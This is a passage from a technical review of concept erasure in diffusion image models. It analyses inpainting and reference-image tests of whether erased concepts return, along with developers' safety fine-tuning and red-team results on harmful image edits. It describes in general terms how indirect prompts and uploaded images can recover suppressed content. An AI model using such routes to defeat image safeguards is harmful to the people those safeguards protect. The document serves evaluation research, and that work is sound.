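It is unclear which network filled the holes. The appendix names an inpainting pipeline from the Diffusers software library, based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the researchers had erased the concepts from version 1.4. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* suggests starting with Stable Diffusion Inpainting, a network trained for inpainting. According to its model card, Hugging Face's *stable diffusion inpainting*, that network has five extra input channels, so a complete set of erased weights from an ordinary model would not fit into it.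 The pipeline also accepts ordinary text-to-image models, though the copy of the documentation hosted by BOINC AI warns that they may perform worse. Lu's group may have loaded the erased models directly, transferred the edited weights into the inpainting network, or repeated the erasures on it.

The choice matters because the dedicated network was trained for 440,000 steps to fill masks. If the unerased score of 29.5 came from that network and the erased scores came from ordinary ones, part of the gap is due to the missing training rather than the erasure. Transferring only UCE's key and value matrices into the dedicated network would preserve nearly everything it had learned about matching a fill to its surroundings.

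### Recognition of the whole picture

The classifier recognised the concept in 62 to 69 percent of the pictures that the erased models completed, compared with 78 percent for the unerased model. These rates are weak evidence that none of the seven methods erased much, because about 81 percent of each picture came straight from the unerased model, and a church is still recognisable with a patch of nonsense in the middle of its façade.

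The results for gradient ascent show how much the area around the mask contributes to recognition. When the gradient ascent models took over a picture after five denoising steps, the classifier recognised the concept 1.1 percent of the time. With a masked picture, the rate is 61.7 percent. It seems unlikely that seeing the area around the mask restored the models' ability to draw churches and golf balls. The rates for the seven methods differ by only 7.4 percentage points with masked pictures, compared with 41.6 points when the models took over after five steps.

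Interpreting the percentages requires the classifier's rate on the same pictures with the hole painted flat grey. If that rate were 60 percent, the unerased model's fill would add 17.7 points and UCE's fill 9.1, about half as much. If it were 68 percent, UCE's fill would add 1.1 points, and gradient ascent's fill would make the picture less recognisable than a grey square does. The table is consistent with either rate. The percentages also cover only the ten kinds of object, so they don't apply to Van Gogh.

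The CLIP score inside the masked region is a better measure because it excludes the surrounding pixels, but it can't show whether the model merely continued what lies next to the mask.

### The puzzle of gradient ascent

In the workshop paper, Lu's group concluded that destructive methods do much worse at inpainting than avoidance-based methods, and took this as evidence that gradient ascent and task vectors remove the model's knowledge of a concept. Consistent with this, gradient ascent has the lowest score in that paper and task vectors the second lowest. In the 2025 paper, however, ESD-u scores 23.9 and gradient ascent 24.8, so a method classed as avoidance appears to leave less of the concept than a destructive one.

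The two tables contain the same three averages, 23.9, 24.8 and 25.9, but assign them to different methods. A fresh run of the experiment would be very unlikely to produce this. The standard deviations for gradient ascent and ESD-u, 2.4 and 3.1, are the same in both tables, so one table probably has its averages in the wrong columns. The recognition rates favour the workshop version because they rank the methods in the same order as its CLIP scores, with gradient ascent lowest, then task vectors, then ESD-u, and ESD-x and UCE at the top. This support is modest because the recognition rates are a weak measure.

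Whichever version of the table is right, showing the model the surroundings helps gradient ascent least. Its pictures already score 24.3 with the prompt alone, and the surroundings change that score by +0.5 in one version and −0.4 in the other. The gain is 3.0 or 5.0 for ESD-u, 2.8 or 1.7 for task vectors, and 4.5 in both versions for UCE. These differences are rough, since one score covers a whole image and the other a square cut from it. This result fits the researchers' view of gradient ascent better than the method's raw score does.

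Its starting score is probably high because it draws something closely related to the concept. The workshop paper reports that a model with English springer spaniels erased by gradient ascent kept producing one distinctive other dog. Any dog matches the phrase "English springer spaniel" fairly well, so a picture of another dog can have a CLIP score of 24. ESD-u can steer so far from the concept's name that the result matches the name less well than a neutral fill would, so its low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost its knowledge of the concept.

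The workshop paper suggests a second possible reason for gradient ascent's resistance. Gradient ascent and task vectors learn from pictures of the concept, whereas ESD and UCE start from its name, so the edits made by the first two methods may apply under more prompts. But the paper also describes training gradient ascent on pictures together with their captions, so that method may depend on the prompt more than this explanation assumes. Inpainting with an empty prompt would help settle the question and would also remove ESD's steering.

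### The Starry Night example

Lu and colleagues highlight task vectors because the method holds up well against optimised text. But when they masked part of a picture of *The Starry Night*, the model still filled the gap with recognisable Van Gogh, even though a task vector had been used to erase Van Gogh from it.

The example shows that resistance to text searches doesn't guarantee resistance to picture inputs. It doesn't establish whether the model retains Van Gogh's style, because four fifths of the painting remained visible, including its palette and many brushstrokes. A simple program that fills holes by copying small patches from the rest of the same image can continue brushstrokes without using data from any other painting. The fill would be better evidence of recovery if it restored something absent from the visible part, such as a particular star or swirl from the original composition.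 Even then, a generator may have memorised the painting separately from the style, since it is one of the most reproduced in the world.

If the workshop table is the correct one, the average score for task vectors falls to 24.8, and the evidence that models edited with this method retain the erased concept consists largely of such sample images.

A model that had never been trained on Van Gogh should still continue his brushstrokes into the masked area, because this requires only ordinary texture. The workshop paper reports, however, that models erased with destructive methods tend to fill the area with unrelated or noisy artefacts. These models have either lost an ability they would have had without any training on Van Gogh, or learned to steer away from his style when they detect it.

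### What the surroundings determine

Brushstrokes are an extreme case because a style is everywhere in the picture, so the unmasked part still shows it. With objects, how much remains visible depends on the mask. If a mask covers half of a large golf ball, the visible arc shows how to complete the circle, and the visible dimples show the pattern to continue. A model that was never trained on golf balls could probably complete this one from its training on other round things and repeated textures. If the mask covers the whole ball, that model would fill the masked area with grass.

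A church is an intermediate case. If walls and a roofline are visible on either side of the hole, a model without the concept would continue the masonry and perhaps add a window. It might also add a tower, since many buildings have one. But little in the visible parts would lead it to put a rose window over the door or a cross on the gable. If the middle of a French horn were hidden, the model would fill it with plausible coils of brass, but the valves would probably be missing or misplaced, since nothing in the outer loops implies them.

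So the features worth scoring are those that belong to the concept and don't follow from the visible part by continuity, symmetry or repetition. The patch-copying program takes little compute and can serve as a lower baseline for finding them, since any feature it reproduces can be filled in without knowledge of the concept. But a trained model that lacks the concept would also do better than the program, so outperforming the program doesn't prove that a model has recovered the concept.

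### Mask size and position as a second control

Let $C$ mean that the complete picture contains the concept, and let $x_V$ be its visible part. For an ideal model with prompt $c$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{P(C\mid x_V,c)}{P(\neg C\mid x_V,c)} = \ln\frac{P(C\mid c)}{P(\neg C\mid c)} + \ln\frac{p(x_V\mid C,c)}{p(x_V\mid \neg C,c)}.$$

The first term on the right is how likely the concept is under the prompt, and the second is the evidence in the surroundings. With no mask, the model returns the picture unchanged. When the mask covers everything, the second term vanishes and the test becomes ordinary text-to-image generation. Averaged over pictures that contain the concept, the second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily two distributions can be told apart. Discarding data never increases this divergence, so enlarging a mask never raises the average evidence.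 Mask size therefore works much like denoising strength, ranging from copying the picture to sampling from the model's prior.

No edit to the model can change the evidence of a golf ball that remains in a noised picture. In a masked picture, the evidence depends on whether the model has learned to associate golf balls with the objects around them, such as greens, flags and clubs. An erasure can weaken those associations, and a model that never saw a golf ball has none. If the mask hides every pixel of the ball and the masked area starts from pure noise, any dimples in the output must come from the model.

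How much of the object a mask hides depends on the mask's position and the object's size. In Lu and colleagues' test, the square would completely hide a centred ball up to 225 pixels across. It would hide about 40 percent of the area of a ball 400 pixels across, and 19 percent of a church that filled the frame. Averaging over 13 concepts with one fixed square therefore mixes tests in which the model has to generate the whole object with tests in which it only has to fill in a missing part.

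A simple model shows which features survive a hole of width $w$. Suppose that along a line across the picture, the correlation between two points at distance $d$ is $e^{-d/\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the scale of the feature. The points at the two edges of the hole then predict a share

$$R^2 = \frac{2}{1+e^{w/\ell}}$$

of the variance at its midpoint.

| Width of the hole | Fine strokes, $\ell=20$ pixels | Medium shapes, $\ell=100$ pixels | Broad areas of colour, $\ell=300$ pixels |
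|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 8% | 69% | 89% |
| 128 pixels | 0.3% | 44% | 79% |
| 225 pixels | below 0.01% | 19% | 64% |
| 400 pixels | below 0.01% | 4% | 42% |

The scales are illustrative, and real surroundings enclose the hole on four sides. As with noise, fine detail is lost first and broad colour last. A hole that touches the border of the picture leaves less information for filling it in. With only one edge visible, the share for medium shapes at 225 pixels drops from 19 to 11 percent.

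These percentages concern the exact arrangement of the strokes. However large the masked area, any visible strip of the painting shows the kind of stroke, so masking is a poor way to test whether a style has been erased. A mask can, however, hide everything that distinguishes a compact object.

If the original content stays under the mask with less than full noise, some of it leaks through. Lu's square covers about 790 latent positions. At a strength of 0.8, where the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.039, a hidden object that differs from its background by one standard deviation throughout the square gives evidence of $e^{0.039\times 790/2}$, or about 5 million to 1. The Diffusers pipeline avoids this by default by starting the masked area from pure noise, but the appendix does not record the strength used.

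### Keeping only a corner or the centre

A separate line of work on unlearning uses much larger masks. In *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) set out to make image-completion models forget chosen training samples while still completing the rest. *Controllable Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models via $\varepsilon$-Constrained Optimization* (2024) varies the visible part of the image in a way that Lu's test does not. The model receives only the central 25 percent of the image in one task, the lower half in another, and the left half in a third. The generator is VQ-GAN, which builds images from a learned set of codes and is not a diffusion model.

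In all three tasks, the method's completions of the pictures to be forgotten were closer to Gaussian noise than those of the other methods compared, and its completions of other pictures lost the least quality. That field counts noise as success, but a model without the concept would not produce noise. Given the lower half of a church, it would draw more wall or sky. Like VisualErase's repainting of Van Gogh, producing noise requires some representation of what the model was meant to forget. The result is useful to a developer who wants a service to refuse certain pictures, but it provides little evidence about whether the network has forgotten them.

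### Surroundings that suggest an absent concept

Even inpainting models with no concept erased add objects that the surroundings don't suggest, which complicates any test that hides the whole object. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026) treats unwanted object insertion as one of the two main faults of existing models. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) describes a related bias toward filling the hole with an object shaped like the mask. A round mask on a lawn could therefore be enough to produce a ball. Lu's square mask at least doesn't trace the object. *EraseLoRA* (Jung, Oh and Kim, 2025) has the opposite aim from a recovery test, to stop a removed object from reappearing. It finds that models often regenerate unwanted objects because they mistake other things in the foreground for background.

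A recovery test should therefore include pictures that never contained the concept. If an erased model puts a golf ball into a masked patch of empty lawn as often as into a patch where a ball had been, the surroundings of the missing ball did not help the model regenerate it.

The prompt can also outweigh the picture around the mask. In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2026) used inpainting to replace objects in photographs, producing 97,722 images in which some of the new objects suit the scene and others plainly don't. An unerased model given the concept's name may be relying on that word more than on the picture, while an erased model can no longer use the word.

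The best evidence that erased concepts return through their associations comes from text prompts. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, erased "horse" and then prompted for scenes such as a jockey at a racetrack. ESD suppressed horses when the prompt named them but still generated them when it described the jockey. Across five erased concepts, such indirect prompts brought the concept back 24.5 percent of the time with SEOT, which manipulates the text vectors during generation, and 3.5 percent with STEREO. STEREO's stronger erasure also damaged related concepts, such as donkeys when horses were erased. It scored 18.0 for preserving them, against 85.1 for SEOT.

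Wang and colleagues argue that no method can escape this trade-off. They measure the overlap $\kappa$ between the region of the model's internal activations that a concept occupies and the regions of other concepts. An edit that erases the concept has to move the activations in its region, and where the regions overlap it moves the neighbours' activations too. Under their assumptions, the average disturbance $\gamma$ to other concepts satisfies

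$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the erased concept, and $L$ limits how fast that probability can change with the activations. For STEREO, the score for preserving neighbours falls from 32.0 for castles, with an estimated overlap of 0.27, to 1.8 for dogs, with 0.89.

If the word "jockey" is enough to bring back a horse, a photograph of a jockey with the area below the rider masked should work at least as well, because it also fixes the rider's posture and height above the ground. No published experiment on erased models appears to have tried this. STEREO's low CLIP score in Lu's masked pictures fits its low rate under indirect prompts, but it also has the lowest score with the prompt alone. The theorem does not settle the question, because its definition of robust erasure covers every possible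 prompt but no pictures, so a model could satisfy it and still complete a masked horse.

### Masked faces

Faces come closest to a case in which the surroundings don't determine what belongs in the masked area. Hair, ears and a collar show that a face is missing, and roughly its age and lighting, but not whose face it is. Research on repairing portraits with unerased models supports this. *When Diffusion Models Forget Who You Are* (2026) compares nine methods on photographs with large parts of the face covered, and finds that those given reference photographs of the person preserve identity far better than generic inpainting, which often produces somebody else's face. *Face inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) uses outside information even when the mask covers only the eye region, giving the denoiser a description of the person's face computed by a face-recognition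 network.

These results suggest that a model with no knowledge of a person would rarely restore the right face behind a large mask. A correct likeness is therefore unlikely to have been copied from the visible part of the picture, which makes faces a much better test than churches or brushstrokes. Masking only the eyes would be less useful, because the nose, mouth and jaw still reveal much of the person's identity.

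An unerased model may be able to generate a celebrity's face and still fill the hole with a stranger's, unless the prompt includes the name or the model has memorised the photograph. Because most erasures disable the name, an experimenter would first have to find pictures whose surroundings alone are enough for the unerased model to fill in the right person, perhaps through a famous costume or setting, and only then try the erased model. No totals from such a test appear to have been published, either for erased people or for nudity.

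## Observations from released image-editing models

Most of the experiments so far used versions of Stable Diffusion that are several years old. People now often edit pictures by uploading a photograph and typing an instruction such as "add a hat to the cat", and the model takes the photograph directly as input instead of starting from a noised copy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people make more than 3 billion images a week with the company's image models, though that figure does not separate edits from pictures made from text alone.

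Developers of released image-editing models publish little about erased styles or objects, and their statements mainly concern sexual images, violence and the likenesses of real people. Filtering the training data limits what a model learns. Fine-tuning a trained model to suppress a concept is the closest equivalent to concept erasure. Checks on prompts, uploaded images and outputs do not change the model's weights. Someone using the finished service sees only the combined effect of these measures.

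### Black Forest Labs' safeguards

Black Forest Labs, founded by several of Stable Diffusion's creators, released the editing model FLUX.1 Kontext in 2025 and FLUX.2, which both generates and edits images, later that year. Each has an open-weight version, labelled [dev], that people can run on their own computers.

Unsloth's *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, a copy of the developer's model card, describes all three safeguards. Black Forest Labs removed several categories of sexual images from the pre-training data, and known child sexual abuse material from the data for later training. It then fine-tuned the model in several rounds to inhibit "certain behaviors and concepts", aiming to prevent both text prompts and uploaded photographs from producing abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images of real people. The technical report by Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), *FLUX.1 Kontext*, adds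 one sentence mentioning classifier-based filtering and adversarial training. The report doesn't specify the training target or which weights changed, so readers can't tell whether the fine-tuning resembles ESD, gradient ascent or something else.

On the company's hosted service, filters check prompts, uploaded images and outputs. With the open weights, the checker is a separate program that the user runs after generation, and the licence requires either a filter or manual review. Testing the open weights without these checks therefore measures the combined effect of data filtering and fine-tuning.

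Outside testers tested 21 checkpoints (versions saved during training) of Kontext, using text alone and uploaded images with text, and then tested the proposed release versions. The model card describes "very high resilience" but gives neither the number of prompts nor their success rate. NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, lists its training, testing and evaluation data as undisclosed.

The later model's card, in Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]*, is more specific about uploaded images. Testers used text alone, one reference image, and several reference images. In a final evaluation after further fine-tuning, outside evaluators compared the model with other open-weight models on about 2,800 prompts. Black Forest Labs concluded that FLUX.2 [dev] was more resilient than the leading alternatives, but the card again gives no rates, overall or for uploaded images.

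### Before and after suppression

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of the fine-tuning. Cinder, an outside testing company, evaluated early, intermediate and final checkpoints of the five open FLUX.2 models, as well as other developers' open-weight models. It used about 3,800 prompts, with and without uploaded images, and people classified the outputs. The released models produced less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open-weight models, and 77 to 98 percent fewer than their own earlier checkpoints.

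The second comparison resembles one between an erased model and its unerased original. If the checkpoints shared the same filtered pre-training data, the filtering can't explain the difference between them. The company also treats deployment moderation as a further reduction, which suggests the tests ran without it. That makes the result better evidence for suppression in the weights than a low violation rate from a finished service would be.

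But the figures combine text-only attacks with attacks that use uploaded images. If, for example, the two kinds were equally common and at first equally successful, a 77 percent overall reduction could mean that every text attack failed while image attacks became only 54 percent less successful. The company also doesn't identify the earlier checkpoints or publish absolute rates. Its chart shows each model's rate relative to that of Hunyuan Image 3.0, the worst model tested.

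Other training could account for part of the reduction. Black Forest Labs distilled the smaller [klein] models, meaning it trained them to reproduce a larger model's results with less computation. These models had the fewest violations, perhaps because of the safety training, but smaller models may also be worse at drawing unusual content. The evaluation did not test whether further fine-tuning could restore the suppressed content.

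The tests with uploaded images also differ from the experiments with golf balls and churches, where the supplied image already contained the erased concept. At least some of Cinder's tests started from photographs without the forbidden content and asked the model to add it. If the model did so, it could not have copied that content from the photograph, even if it copied the person's likeness. Such a violation would be strong evidence that the model could still generate the content. Passing the test would be ambiguous, because the model might have blocked the instruction without losing the ability. Cinder's labellers also recorded whether a model ignored the prompt, cropped the image or obscured part of it. A model can learn to avoid an output in these ways while still representing the concept.

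Data filtering evidently did not solve the problem on its own. *Black Forest Labs (FLUX)*, by ActiveFence, another testing contractor, describes checkpoints from before the safety tuning as susceptible to malicious prompts and inputs, though it gives no rates. Stable Diffusion 2.0 had also produced explicit images after training on filtered data. Black Forest Labs says one reason is that a model can combine features that are lawful on their own into an unlawful image. A model may therefore sometimes produce a concept it was never trained on, so the rate for such a model can't be assumed to be zero.

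Outside researchers can't easily repeat the comparison. Black Forest Labs (2025) describes FLUX.2 [dev] as a derivative of a FLUX.2 base model. The European Open Source AI Index links to the same [dev] weights under both "base model" and "end user model", and found no training code, list of data sources or paper. The company has since moved on to FLUX 3, whose training summary (Black Forest Labs, 2026) describes more than a billion images, including "safety-filtered" datasets. The company's *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) also mentions filtering for harmful and illegal content. These descriptions of the data don't show what the finished model can draw.

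### Statements from other developers

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes filtering the training data, screening requests before generation, and using a separate model to examine prompts, uploaded images and generated images. The system also analyses uploads and prompts together to catch malicious edits. The card mentions no fine-tuning that suppresses a concept in the image model itself.

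OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce violating images. For GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in the release, 77.0 percent of prompts led to a safe image, the checks blocked 21.9 percent, and 1.09 percent produced a violating image that got through. For sexual content, the figures were 10.4, 89.1 and 0.52 percent. These sexual-content figures are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, which would make 0.52 percent one image and the previous version's 2.07 percent four. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between those two rates.

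The 89.1 percent shows how much the system depends on blocking, but it doesn't show how often the model would have drawn the forbidden content, because the category includes every prompt the moderation system blocked and some of its checks run before generation. OpenAI also doesn't report results for uploaded images separately. It groups "image-based requests" with religious satire, jailbreak attempts and other cases.

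Google publishes less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) list dataset filtering, several stages of training and product-level safety filters, but give no safety results for uploaded images. According to both model cards, the models occasionally copy and paste from the user's picture when editing. Google treats this as a quality problem, but it means that in current systems too, a concept in an edited picture may be copied directly from the user's picture.

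| Model | Training data | Fine-tuning to suppress concepts | Checks on images | Published results for uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | Filtered | Yes, for text and uploads | Uploads and outputs on the hosted service; separate checker for open weights | Description only |
| FLUX.2 | Filtered | Yes, for text and uploads | Uploads and outputs | Combined with text prompts |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Filtered | None described | Uploads and outputs | Combined with text prompts |
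| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Flash-Lite Image | Filtered | Safety training, with no concepts specified | Product filters, with no details | None |

*HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes two checks on its training data. A classifier removes potentially inappropriate images, and a second model then checks quality by testing whether each before-and-after pair shows a meaningful change. Neither check, as described, addresses whether a model could learn to alter a photograph in harmful ways by combining edits that are harmless separately.

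A refusal by a hosted service reveals equally little about the weights. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) planned to build a test set by turning safe images into harmful ones and the reverse. It abandoned the first direction because Nano Banana, Google's image editor, would not generate explicit harmful content. The model may have been unable to draw it, or a filter may have blocked it.

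### One model with and without its checks

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired each of 660 images, half of them unsafe, with nine instructions, making 5,940 requests. The instructions included neutral edits such as adjusting brightness, edits that reduce harm, and edits meant to increase it. They sent every request to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, Alibaba's hosted Qwen editor, and the open-weight Qwen model underlying that editor. Testing both versions of Qwen let them separate the effect of the hosted editor's checks from that of the model's weights.

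| System | Neutral edit of a safe image | Neutral edit of an unsafe image | Harmful edit of an unsafe image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 89.4% | 75.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT | 93.2% | 77.6% | 18.3% |
| Qwen, hosted | 98.5% | 88.0% | 87.7% |
| Qwen, open weights | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(Each figure is the share of requests for which the system returned an image.)

The open Qwen model never refused, so the hosted version's refusals probably came from the service around it. That service blocked 61.9 percent of requests involving unsafe sexual images, compared with 11.8 percent for unsafe images overall. Its errors did not include a reason.

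The 100 percent score does not rule out suppression in the open Qwen weights, because Yang and colleagues recorded only whether an image came back, not what it showed. A model that had learned to crop or obscure forbidden content would score the same as a model with no safeguards.

The neutral edits of unsafe pictures bear more directly on copying. Gemini and GPT mostly refused harmful instructions but returned an image for about three quarters of these edits. Faithfully adjusting a picture's brightness preserves its content, so a service can return forbidden content that its model might never generate from text. Erasing a concept from the model would prevent this only if the erasure also made the model alter pictures of that concept.

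*UniSAFE* (2026), another benchmark, gives an automated judge both the original and the edited image so that the judge can identify new content. This makes it easier to distinguish copying from recovery, but the verdict depends mainly on the edited image, so content carried over from the upload can still count as a violation. To measure the effect of suppression alone, a developer would need to run the same uploads through the model before and after fine-tuning, with the checks off both times, and score added content separately from copied content.

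### Reading a reference image directly

An evaluation like that would still differ from the noise experiments on Stable Diffusion. In image-to-image translation, generation starts from a noised latent of the supplied image, whereas FLUX.1 Kontext starts from noise and receives the reference image separately. The autoencoder turns the reference into a sequence of latent vectors, called tokens, and the model appends them to the tokens of the image it is generating. Each token keeps its row and column, and an extra position index shows which image it belongs to.

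Batifol and colleagues train the model on triples of a reference image $y$, an instruction $c$ and a target image $x$. They add noise only to the target, using Flux's linear mixture to produce $z_t$, and train the network to predict $\epsilon-x$ from $z_t$, the noise level $t$, $y$ and $c$. The reference stays free of noise at every step, so even at $t=1$, when $z_t$ is pure noise, the network still receives details such as the dimples on a golf ball.

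For an ideal model choosing between finished images $A$ and $B$, the odds are now

$$\ln\frac{P(A\mid z_t,y,c)}{P(B\mid z_t,y,c)}=\ln\frac{p(A\mid y,c)}{p(B\mid y,c)}+\ln\frac{p(z_t\mid A)}{p(z_t\mid B)}.$$

At the start, the second term is zero, because pure noise favours neither image. The reference affects the result only through the first term, which the model has learned. With a noised photograph, by contrast, the evidence from the photograph is in the second term, which erasure cannot change.

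Suppression can therefore be more thorough in this kind of editor. SDEdit's mathematical limit forces any suitable denoiser to return a lightly noised image nearly unchanged, but Kontext has no such constraint to reproduce its reference. Fine-tuning could train it to return an empty lawn when the reference shows a golf ball. But an editor can also copy the ball perfectly, even though generation starts from pure noise. Changing the denoising strength no longer controls how much of the supplied image the model receives.

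Copying is also harder to recognise because Kontext can place an object from the reference in another setting, show it from a different angle, or apply the style of one picture to a new scene. A model that had never learned Van Gogh's style might still draw a bicycle in that style when given one of his paintings, because it had learned to transfer styles in general. It would draw new brushstrokes using information from the painting about how they should look.

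A more informative test would ask for features that the reference image doesn't show. For example, an editor with churches erased could be given a photograph of a church's front and asked to show the building from behind. Continuing the walls and roof requires only general knowledge of buildings. Adding a rounded apse at the east end would be better evidence that the model retained some information about churches, provided the front didn't already imply one. Repeating the test with an unfamiliar building would help show how much the editor can infer from a single view.

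Using several reference images makes the distinction even harder to draw. FLUX.2 accepts more than one, and gen-ai.news' *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 3 Image with multi-step editing* (2026) reports that its successor accepts up to ten. If one image showed a plain white ball and another showed a dimpled surface, an editor could combine them into a golf ball that neither image contained, without having learned about golf balls.

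### Newer architectures

The erasure methods may not carry over to Flux either. UCE edits the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion, but Flux has no separate layers of this kind. Its first blocks use different weights for text and image tokens but let all the tokens exchange information. Its next 38 blocks use the same weights for both. In Kontext, the reference tokens also pass through these blocks, so changing the weights there can affect the prompt, the reference and the output. That might extend an erasure to uploaded pictures, or damage unrelated image edits.

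*FlowErase-RL* (2026) attributes the poor transfer of existing methods to Flux's different training process and its use of a transformer instead of a U-Net. *GEM* (2026) compares erasure methods on Flux but leaves out STEREO and Receler, because the methods or their available code did not work on Flux or Stable Diffusion 3. *GEM* also had to adapt Ablating Concepts by training the query and key weights in Flux's first kind of block. Methods with the same name can therefore change different parts of Flux than they do of a U-Net model.

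Kontext also has its own weights. Its training started from a text-to-image version of FLUX.1 and continued on millions of image pairs. In that second stage, the [dev] version was trained only on editing. Erasing churches from the original FLUX.1 would not change an existing copy of Kontext, and churches erased before the editing training might return during it. No published experiment appears to have erased a harmless concept from an editor like Kontext and then tested the editor with reference images of that concept.
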